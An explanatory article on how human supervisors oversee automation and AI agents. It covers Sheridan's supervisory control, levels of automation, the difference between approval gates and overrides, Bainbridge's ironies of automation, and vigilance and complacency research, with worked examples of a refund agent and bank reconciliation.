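# Separating human supervisors from the automation they oversee

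## What does it mean to separate the supervisor from the automation?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Almost all of it has a person in charge. A pilot watches the instruments while an autopilot holds the course, and a crew watches while a control system regulates a reactor. AI agents are a newer example. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions through tools such as files, browsers and databases. It might work through a company's customer complaints while an employee looks on. In each case, the supervisor is the person who sets the machine's goals and limits, watches it and can step in, but does not carry out the steps. The user is the person who gives the machine its task and wants the result.

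The two may or may not be the same person. The supervisor may do none of the work or much of it, and may have to rely on the machine to find out what it is doing. A designer who calls the human "separate from the automation" could be referring to any of these things, and the human can be separate from the automation in one respect and closely tied to it in another.

### Manual control, supervisory control and full automation

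Under manual control, a person works on the process directly. Someone who heats a house by hand notices the cold, opens a valve on the boiler and shuts it when the room is warm. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again a control loop, and here the person closes the loop. A thermostat closes it instead, while the person picks a temperature, checks the dial now and then, and turns the boiler off if something smells of burning. Under full automation, the system would also choose the temperature, and nobody would stand ready to overrule it.

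The thermostat is a simple example of supervisory control, a concept that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, depicted this as a computer placed between the operator and the process. A low-level loop runs between the computer and the process, many times a second if necessary, and a high-level loop runs between the operator and the computer.

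Supervisory control takes its name from the relationship between a manager and staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compared the supervisor to a manager who gives general directives, which staff turn into detailed actions before reporting back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer must close its own loop and act on new information with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The report also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only translates commands or condenses data for display. According to the report, the supervisor may not know which is happening, since he or she sees and acts through the computer either way.

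### The five functions of a supervisor

Sheridan broke the supervisor's work into five functions.

- **Plan:** work out what the process and the machine can do, then settle the goals, the constraints and the general strategy.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions for the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy call this "instructing".
- **Monitor:** watch the machine carry out the instructions and make small adjustments, such as moving the target value of an automatic controller.
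- **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another, or take over by hand.
- **Learn:** draw from experience whatever will make the next plan better.

Two feedback loops connect the supervisor's tasks. In the shorter one, a supervisor who has intervened often goes straight back to teaching by stopping the machine, correcting the instruction and letting it run again. The longer loop goes from intervening through learning to planning, and may take days or months. Sheridan and Hennessy drew a third, very quick loop within monitoring, for small adjustments.

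The number five is a convention. Sheridan also gave a list of six in 1984, with "discover when it fails or completes its task" as a separate item. A later list on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) also has six, but adds diagnosing problems instead. Both additions come between watching and stepping in. Supervisors probably have trouble at this point, because a person can watch a screen faithfully and still not realize that something on it calls for action.

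A person also doesn't have to perform all five functions. In nuclear plants of the early 1980s, as Sheridan and Hennessy described them, electronic safeguards already made the most drastic interventions, setting off the main emergency responses to extreme abnormalities, such as high-pressure coolant injection. The crew handled the follow-up and managed the less threatening failures entirely.

Sheridan's framework has held up fairly well for software, with changes. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their way of working as a diagram. The researchers derived seven stages from these diagrams: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning guidance the developer keeps repeating into something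 reusable). Participants had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew, though they were told they need not follow it, so the similarity is weaker evidence that the framework fits. The differences are more informative. The manual fix stage has the developer writing code instead of supervising, and waiting and reviewing are now stages in their own right, which suggests that a good part of the supervision happens after the agent has finished a piece of work.

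### Ten levels of automation

The five functions describe what a supervisor does, but they leave open how much the machine may do before it needs the supervisor. The usual answer to that is a ten-level scale. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and most people now know it from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase it runs:

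1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
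10. It selects and carries out every action, and the person has no say.

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four classes of function that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. They did not intend one number to describe a whole system. For example, software that collects every document in an insurance claim without help but leaves the decision to a human adjuster has a high level of automation for acquiring information and a low level for selecting a decision.

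Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, criticized the scale in a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable site. He objected that a single line from 1 to 10 can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control, and that it implies that full automation is the goal. The first objection is fair, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The second seems a little harsh on a paper meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

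### Approval gate and override

Baum and Laux (2026) raise a different objection that bears more directly on the supervisor's role. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, they argue that the scale measures degree and so misses a change of kind between levels 5 and 6.

A person can stop a proposed action at both level 5 and level 6, but the levels differ when nobody is there to respond. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, so it waits indefinitely. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time, so the action goes ahead. More generally, an absent human means no action at levels 1 to 5, while from level 6 upwards the machine carries on.

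Baum and Laux use this to define precisely two phrases that people tend to use loosely. A human is *in the loop* when the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution. A human is *on the loop* when the process produces its output by default, but the human can prevent, change or override it. They liken the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. In software oversight terms, level 5 is an approval gate, where the process cannot continue until a person agrees, and level 6 gives the person an override, which lets them stop or change a process that would otherwise continue by itself.

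Two cases can seem to blur the line between an approval gate and an override. In the first, an official routinely countersigns everything without thought. Baum and Laux still count this as a gate, because nothing takes effect until the official signs. In the second, a supervisor watches closely and deliberately lets an action pass. She has made no causal difference to that action, although her watching still matters because she would have caught a bad one. If she does use her veto, she becomes necessary to that outcome, which is why a frequently used override and an approval gate can feel so alike to the person at the desk. They differ when she does nothing, because the action then goes ahead under an override but not under a gate.

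Baum and Laux's taxonomy classifies people by their place in the chain of causes, without ranking the gate above the override. They call someone a human overseer only if that person is prepared for the job and in a position to monitor, intervene and substantially reduce the risk. A person who must click "approve" on every item and does so without judgement doesn't qualify, while a well-placed person with an override may. Whether someone does any good in a given position is an empirical question that the taxonomy doesn't settle.

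In software, the choice between a veto and an approval gate can depend on a single setting. *Set Human Oversight*, a product documentation page from the industrial software company HiveMQ, describes three "lanes" for an AI agent's actions. In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without approval, and in the controlled lane, it acts only after a person explicitly approves. In the supervised lane, the agent submits the action and waits, and if nobody responds before a timeout, it either goes ahead or drops the action, depending on what the customer has selected. The person has a veto if the customer selected going ahead, while the same screen and buttons serve as an approval gate if the customer selected dropping the action.

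### Three kinds of separation

The causal distinction settles only whether the machine can run without the person, not who that person is or where their information comes from. The literature has no agreed vocabulary to distinguish these matters, so the three labels below are working terms.

*Separation of tasks* means that the machine carries out the work and the person only supervises it. *Separation of persons* means that the supervisor is someone other than the user or operator who benefits from the work. *Separation of means* means that the supervisor's information and power to stop the process do not depend on the supervised system.

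Tasks, persons and means can be separated to different degrees, as in Sheridan and Hennessy's example of an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The tasks are separate because the doors close by themselves, and the persons are separate because the operator is not the passenger. The means are only partly separate, because the operator sees the passenger with his own eyes but the button acts through the same relay logic that closes the doors. If the relays stick, the button is useless.

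Any of the three kinds of separation can also occur alone. A developer who sets a coding agent to work on her own project, reads only the agent's account of its progress and stops it from the agent's own window has only separation of tasks. In a bank, a loan officer might prepare each application with an AI tool while a colleague in the risk department, who can halt any loan, reads only the tool's report. The persons are separate, but the officer still does much of the work and the colleague depends on the tool. A driver using lane-keeping software shares the steering with it and is also the one who wants to arrive, but she has a windscreen and a mechanical brake that don't depend on the software.

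Giving the supervisor separate means does not guarantee independent judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an AI early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can override its priorities. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger, and this influence persists even when she overrules the system. Even if she looked at every patient directly, her judgement would not be fully independent.

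### One refund agent, four arrangements

Suppose a retailer's service desk uses an AI agent to handle refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message, the order history and any photos of damaged goods, and works out what the retailer owes. A clerk on the same desk supervises the agent, and her day is easier when the queue is short. The retailer could arrange her job in four ways.

(a) The agent gives advice. The clerk decides each refund and makes the payment herself.

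(b) The agent decides on each refund and prepares the payment. Nothing goes out until the clerk presses "approve" in the agent's window.

(c) The agent holds each refund for an hour and then pays it, unless the clerk has cancelled it in that window.

(d) The clerk sets a spending limit in the retailer's payment system. The agent pays whatever falls under it, and once a week she reviews a sample of cases from the agent's log.

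| Arrangement | Level | If the clerk does nothing | Tasks separate? | Persons separate? | Means separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Decides on advice | 4 | No refund | No | No | Power to stop: yes. Information: no |
| (b) Approves each | 5 | No refund | Partly | No | No |
| (c) Veto within an hour | 6 | Refund goes out | Yes | No | No |
| (d) Limit and weekly sample | About 8 | Refund goes out, up to the limit | Yes | No | Power to stop: yes. Information: no |

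The "partly" in row (b) is debatable. Many people would call the clerk a supervisor, since the agent does everything that looks like work. But every refund needs her approval, which makes her an actor within the process on Baum and Laux's account. Approving items one by one also falls outside the strict definition of supervisory control, which requires the computer to act on a blanket authorisation.

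In (c) the order of events matters more than the delay. The money moves only after the hour is up, so the clerk can stop the refund she is looking at, and Baum and Laux would class her with someone who watches in real time. If the agent paid at once and she had an hour to complain, she could only influence later refunds.

That is her position in (d) when she reads the weekly sample. Baum and Laux call such review asynchronous. They call the spending limit anticipatory because it restricts, before any claim arrives, what the agent may do. A bad refund under the limit has already been paid by the time she sees it, but she can lower the limit or rewrite the agent's instructions for the following week, which is Sheridan's long loop from learning back to planning. If the agent passes claims above the limit to her for a decision, she is a gate for those claims and holds an override for the rest.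 One person can easily have both roles, and a single label for the whole system would hide this.

Every entry in the column for persons is "no" because the clerk works on the team that wants the queue cleared, so she has a motive to clear claims as well as a duty to check them. The retailer could change every entry to "yes" by giving the job to someone in the finance department. It could also separate the means by letting the supervisor read the orders and photographs directly and putting a stop control in the payment system, outside the agent's software. Neither change would alter the levels on the ten-level scale. The changes are worth making together, because a finance clerk who has an hour to veto a claim but can read only the agent's summary would still let through a false claim that the agent had summarised as a good one, even though the tasks and persons are separate.

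## Should people and machines be given separate jobs at all?

The retailer with the refund agent could change which work went to the agent and which to the clerk, but all four arrangements divided the work between person and machine in some way. Psychologists and engineers have argued since the early 1950s about whether dividing work like this is a good way to design a job. Some would give each task to whichever party does it better. Others reply that a person who stops doing the work soon becomes unable to supervise it, or that people and machines should keep sharing tasks.

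### The Fitts list

The best-known rule for dividing jobs between people and machines goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report he edited and wrote with nine colleagues, compared people with the machines of the day. The rows below are not pairs.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
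|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
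| Exercising judgement | |

Designers turned the Fitts list into a rule that each function should go to whichever party, human or machine, does it better. This is the simplest argument for separating their tasks. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the list, or a variant of it, more than any other technique.

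People who repeat the list tend to leave out the pages around it. In those pages, Fitts and his co-authors doubted that a system would work if automatic equipment controlled the traffic and people monitored it. People grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do. A controller who must take over in an emergency also needs to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead, for example with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people moving the traffic and automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

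The classic source for separating tasks between people and machines also argues against the separation that supervisory control depends on. It presents its view of human monitors only as a hypothesis and calls for studies of power plants and military lookout posts to test it.

### Jordan's reply

Nehemiah Jordan's *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963) opens with two practitioners' complaint that ten years of work had produced no adequate method for allocating functions. Jordan accepted the facts in the lists of human and machine abilities, but he thought the work had failed because it compared people with machines.

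A designer who compares a person with a machine has to describe what the person does in terms that also fit machines, such as speed, force or accuracy. Once the designer has described a function that exactly, an engineer can usually build a machine that performs it better. The comparison therefore tends to remove the person from the system, whatever the designer intended. Jordan held that people and machines are complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, and that the designer's job is to combine them.

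De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier and was by then calling his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". They still defend the list, arguing that it never reduced people to machines, because its human column consists largely of abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. They also object that theories of complementarity don't tell a designer whether to automate a given function, and that no observation would clearly prove such theories wrong.

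The objection about proof is a good one, but the defence of the human column is weaker than it was. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and flexibility is now one of the main attractions of AI agents. A designer who applied the list to an agent today would find less and less reason to keep a person at all. There may be other reasons to keep one, such as the need for someone to answer for the outcome, but the list doesn't include them.

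### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked on industrial process control. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues in six steps that the usual way of dividing work between people and machines undermines itself.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remainder, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.
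2. The operator also gets two new duties, which are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't easily tell whether the swinging readings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
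4. An operator who hasn't been running the process lacks a current picture of it. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one.
5. Takeovers happen when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary running.
6. Watching fails as well. Attention lapses when little happens, and no one can check in real time a computer that decides faster and on more information than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

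Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could do. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so those systems may need the most spending on training. Companies may also be slow to notice the problem while they still have supervisors who learned the job by hand.

The argument is strongest for a process that nobody can safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which makes the operator's fading skills matter much less. Her claim about checking is also too strong as a general rule, because some work is far easier to check than to do. For example, a person who could never find the factors of a large number can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Her claim holds best for decisions that have no quick test.

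She did not want everyone to return to manual control either. She suggested a short period of hands-on work in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The experiments she cited had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

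Bainbridge's argument still applies to more recent allocation schemes. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings proposed automating basic skills first and keeping people for work that needs expertise under high uncertainty. If Bainbridge is right, this would cause trouble, because people would step in at the hardest moment without recent practice. In a limited experiment Cummings reported, supervisory control helped under normal conditions and could slow people down in a simulated accident, though it did no worse than manual control. This suggests that the benefit of automation may disappear in an emergency without turning into a loss, a milder result than Bainbridge's argument implies.

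### New work in place of the old

Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Fitts's rule rests on the opposite assumption, that a designer can hand a task to a machine and leave the rest of the job as it was. In Dekker and Woods's view, a table of who does what describes a job that will no longer exist once the machine arrives. They wanted designers to ask instead, of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

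In aviation, for example, Bainbridge noted that people make the same kinds of slip when they set up automatic equipment as they do under manual control. They correct manual slips within seconds, but may get no prompt feedback on setup slips. Automation gives the pilot less flying to do but adds a programming task, which brings its own errors.

Directing AI agents looks like another case. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen describes developers who review an agent's plan before it starts. A plan often runs to 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred. Nearly all of it is fine, and it is all written in the same confident tone. The developers must also set directions and constraints for a whole group of agents, which Friedrichsen compares to managing staff. He has not yet seen anyone receive management training for it. This is a practitioner's account, not a measurement, but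 writing code by hand involved neither task in this form.

Dekker and Woods are probably right that automation changes the work, but their argument is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether the software or the clerk will approve payments. A person or a machine has to do each task, and a designer who refuses to allocate it usually leaves the decision to chance.

### Coactive design

Human-autonomy teaming is the main alternative to a clean division of labour. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) define it as people and autonomous agents working toward a common goal in distinct roles that depend on each other. This definition excludes a person who stands by until the machine fails.

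In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the idea into a method that requires three properties, each of which must hold in both directions.

- **Observability:** each party can see the other's relevant status, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning its own.
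- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does.

Suppose a person has to get a distant robot to turn a valve. The designer first splits the job into small steps, such as finding the valve, choosing a grip and turning the wheel. For each step, the designer rates whether the robot can do it reliably alone, can do it unreliably, needs help or can't do it. The designer then rates whether the person's help is required, would make the step more reliable or would only make it faster. Next, the designer repeats the ratings with the person performing the step and the robot helping. If the robot finds valves unreliably and the person can spot them on camera, the designer adds a way for the robot to show its guess and for the person to correct it. A Fitts-style table would only have assigned "find the valve" to one of them.

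Johnson's group used the method in a 2013 virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and came first. The win is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill.

Sharing a task has drawbacks too. Each exchange between person and machine takes time, and a person who is busy helping one machine can't watch five others. Driving involves a similar choice between shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer together and sense each other's forces through the wheel, and traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink took opposite sides but concluded by favouring traded control in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

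Coactive design has a further drawback that matters particularly for supervision. A supervisor who has helped to steer a piece of work knows it better than an onlooker would, but is less independent because they are partly checking their own decisions.

### Tool or teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, who also criticized the ten-level scale, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that "teammate" is the wrong model for a computer. He says it leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or filling a display with information. It also blurs responsibility, because software can't take blame, lose a job or go to court as a colleague can. He prefers powerful tools that people clearly control and answer for.

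Defenders of teaming can reply that a team need not consist of equals, because "team" describes how closely the parties must coordinate and leaves open who is responsible. A surgeon, for example, relies on an assistant's observations and still answers for the operation. Much of the disagreement is about the word, since a designer could require all three of Johnson's properties in something that everyone calls a tool. The disagreement about responsibility is more serious, because if the label makes people challenge a machine less often, it does harm even when the contract clearly specifies who is in charge.

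### The argument restated for AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's reasoning to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent lose the practice that kept their judgement sharp, and then have to judge the agent's work with weaker judgement.

Mitchell and her co-authors add two points to the older argument. Bainbridge's operators watched a plant for an employer, whereas the user of an agent is often also its overseer and has to assess each step while wanting the result. Mitchell's group also fears a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless oversight today could shape the agents people oversee later. The group's remedies would mostly be familiar to Bainbridge. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people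 work out what is happening, and employers to rotate overseers and protect their skills in the underlying work.

Their position paper relies partly on indirect evidence. A study of brain activity in people who write essays with AI help, for example, doesn't measure how well anyone supervises an agent. The comparison with industrial plants is also imperfect. Friedrichsen concedes that office work seldom forces a decision within seconds, although employers who expect superhuman output can bring the time pressure back.

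The larger difference is that the designers Bainbridge described automated what they could specify, whereas developers of AI agents automate tasks that nobody has fully specified. Her operators may have been too slow to check the machine's answer, but a correct answer existed. Mitchell and colleagues note that long texts and code often have no single correct version to compare with, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. This makes checking harder in that there is no rule to check against, but it also gives the person something to contribute, since the user may know things about the purpose of the work that the agent was never told.

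### One month's accounts

Every month a company's accountant compares the bank statement with the payments in the ledger and explains whatever doesn't match. The cause might be a bank fee, a customer paying in two parts or, occasionally, fraud. Suppose software takes over the matching.

The Fitts list makes this an easy case, since the software does the routine matching and the accountant handles the mismatches. On this view, the division fails only if someone misjudges who is better at a task, for example by letting the software decide cases of suspected fraud. A researcher could quickly test who is better by giving both the same statements with known errors and counting how many each misses. Jordan's argument implies that the company will repeat this comparison after every upgrade until the accountant has nothing left to do. Staffing records would show whether this happens better than a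 laboratory study would.

If Bainbridge is right, an accountant who sees only mismatches will forget what normal payments look like and get worse at handling the mismatches too. Checking that the totals agree won't catch every software error, such as a payment credited to the wrong customer's invoice for the same amount. To test Bainbridge's prediction, one group of accountants could match a tenth of the lines by hand for six months while another group only monitored. Both groups could then work through a month in which the software had failed. A one-hour experiment would be too short for skills to fade.

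Dekker and Woods would look for new tasks that the automation creates. For example, someone now maintains the matching rules, and the sales staff start telling customers how to word their payment references. Observers can count the hours and errors, but almost any result fits the claim that "the work will change." The claim becomes testable when a researcher names beforehand which tasks will grow.

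Coactive design suggests that problems will arise wherever the accountant knows something but can't tell the software, such as that a certain customer always pays in instalments. To test this, researchers can run the same software with and without the extra displays and controls, and compare errors and total time. They could test Shneiderman's worry by telling half the accountants that the program is a teammate and the other half that it is a tool, then counting how often each group challenges a bad match.

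Bainbridge's remedy and coactive design both keep the accountant taking part in the work, which takes time every month. Let *c* be the monthly cost of that time, *p* the chance of a serious software error in a month, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *d* the amount by which taking part raises the accountant's chance of catching it. Counting only this benefit, taking part is worth the cost when *p* × *L* × *d* is greater than *c*. If *c* is $300, *p* is 2% and *L* is $40,000, *d* must exceed 37.5 percentage points. If *L* is $400,000, *d* must exceed only 3.75 points. The company can estimate the other quantities from its own books, but *d* depends on how much worse people are at noticing errors in work they only watch.

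## How well do people monitor automation they do not operate?

Since the 1940s, researchers have used clock faces, cockpit tasks, reactor simulators and cars to measure how much worse people are at noticing errors in work they only watch. Their studies have not produced a single figure, and researchers still disagree about whether the laboratory results hold for trained professionals.

### Mackworth's clock test

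The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why people keeping watch missed signals. Noyes's short history of the field describes the test Mackworth devised in 1948. Military personnel watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. As the session went on, they missed more double steps and took longer to report those they saw. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

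Mackworth also looked for remedies and found that shorter spells, breaks and feedback all helped, as did amphetamines for a short time. An employer could adopt the first three fairly cheaply, though when real failures are rare there is little to give feedback about.

The decline is steeper in some tasks than in others. In an air traffic control experiment, 48 men watched a display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours, with ten signals in each half hour. Only the group with 16 targets became slower over time, mostly because very late responses became more common. This matters for supervision because the average delay can look harmless even when a few delays are long enough to cause an accident.

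Later researchers have found the same decrement in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, drive partly automated trains and oversee industrial processes. Mackworth's test differs from these jobs in an important way, because his participants had no machine to rely on, whereas a supervisor watches a system that usually gets things right.

### Complacency

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed while they did other tasks by hand. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency.

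When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. They missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention and the machine's recent behavior gave them no reason to check it.

It is debatable whether "complacency" is a fair word for this. Someone with three things to watch ought to look less often at the one that seldom goes wrong. This is a mistake only if the person looks less often than the risk justifies, which a detection rate alone can't show. An experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal observer would check the system, given its failure rate and the harm a miss would do, and compare that with how often people actually checked it. But the practical problem remains even if the monitor is behaving sensibly, because an employer who gives a supervisor other work should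 expect fewer checks on a system that has been behaving well.

The result is also hard to reconcile with Mackworth's, since his participants had nothing to do except watch and still got worse. The results probably differ because the signals and the length of the watch differed. A failed instrument reading is easier to recognise than a slightly longer jump of a pointer, and Mackworth's participants had to watch for two hours, which is a long time to look for either signal.

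### Losing the picture

A supervisor may notice a failure quickly and still be unable to deal with it. Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. Researchers describe someone who has lost this awareness, or the skill to act on it, as "out of the loop".

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a rule-based program that recommends or makes decisions. They varied how much control the person kept and then made the program fail. People who had worked with more automation knew less about the situation and did worse when they had to continue by hand. People stayed more aware at intermediate levels of automation, where they still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working out answers to passively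 receiving them. Their explanation implies that even an alert onlooker, not just a bored one, will know less than a participant.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual work with two degrees of automation in a cockpit task, with a similar result. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Keeping one decision for the pilots seems to have kept them more attentive, but their faster responses do not show that they made better decisions about whether to fire.

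### The lumberjack trade-off

These experiments suggest that automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Three of them and another colleague had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies.

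The researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises if the machine does more within one stage of a task, such as analysing information, or if it also takes over later stages. The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. Two conditions got different ranks only if they differed significantly.

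They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose performance is worst at low automation, best at medium and in between at high. Performance rises with automation in two of the three pairs and falls in one, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. Tau is +1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

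| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of more automation in routine work is the most consistent result, while the costs vary more between experiments. More automation reduced awareness in five experiments, had no effect on it in four and increased it in two. People reported less work in six experiments, more in two and no difference in four.

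The tau values in the table measure how consistent the direction of an effect is, not its size. A drop of one second and a drop of one minute count equally if both are statistically significant. A designer therefore can't learn from these figures how much performance will suffer after a breakdown, only that it tends to suffer more.

The trade-off looked sharpest in the six experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that selects an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual work would be a serious concern. This fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but the −0.90 apparently comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The difference is worth testing further, but this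 result is a weak basis for a design rule.

If the trade-off is real, the right amount of automation depends on how often the machine fails. Let *g* be the gain per case from extra automation when it works, *h* the extra loss when it fails, and *p* the chance of failure. The extra automation is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × *h*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *g* / (*g* + *h*). Suppose a more automated refund desk saves $2 of a clerk's time per claim, but loses an extra $400 on each claim the agent gets wrong because the clerk no longer knows the cases well. The change saves money overall only if the agent is wrong on fewer than about one claim in 200.

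### The reactor simulator

In most of the pooled experiments, the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear power plant's whole control room, and did not find the trade-off.

Eight crews worked with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, one of them manual. Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in a rejoinder to their critics. For about 30 minutes, a crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The right response was to close a separate block valve. A disturbance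 elsewhere in the plant, such as a steam leak, came next, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Each event brought the relief system back into use and exposed the stuck valve again.

More automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews handled the failure. The workload effect that the lumberjack model predicts did not appear either. Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the model's prediction, and the trend accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

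Wickens and colleagues raised five objections.

- The valve failed, while the procedure system itself kept working as designed. A system that helps with faults might well improve fault handling as long as it does not break down.
- The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
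- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had also doubted the model in a 2018 exchange, where they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody should expect to deduce control-room performance from a collection of small experiments.

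Skraaning and Jamieson's answer on the number of crews is fairly persuasive. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least slightly larger than the standard deviation of the crew-by-crew differences, which is a big effect. They accept that their original statistical power may have been low. But they added data from two more scenarios, which raised the stated power to 94%, and still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). The 94% applies only to effects at least as large as the calculation assumed, so a smaller negative effect could still exist.

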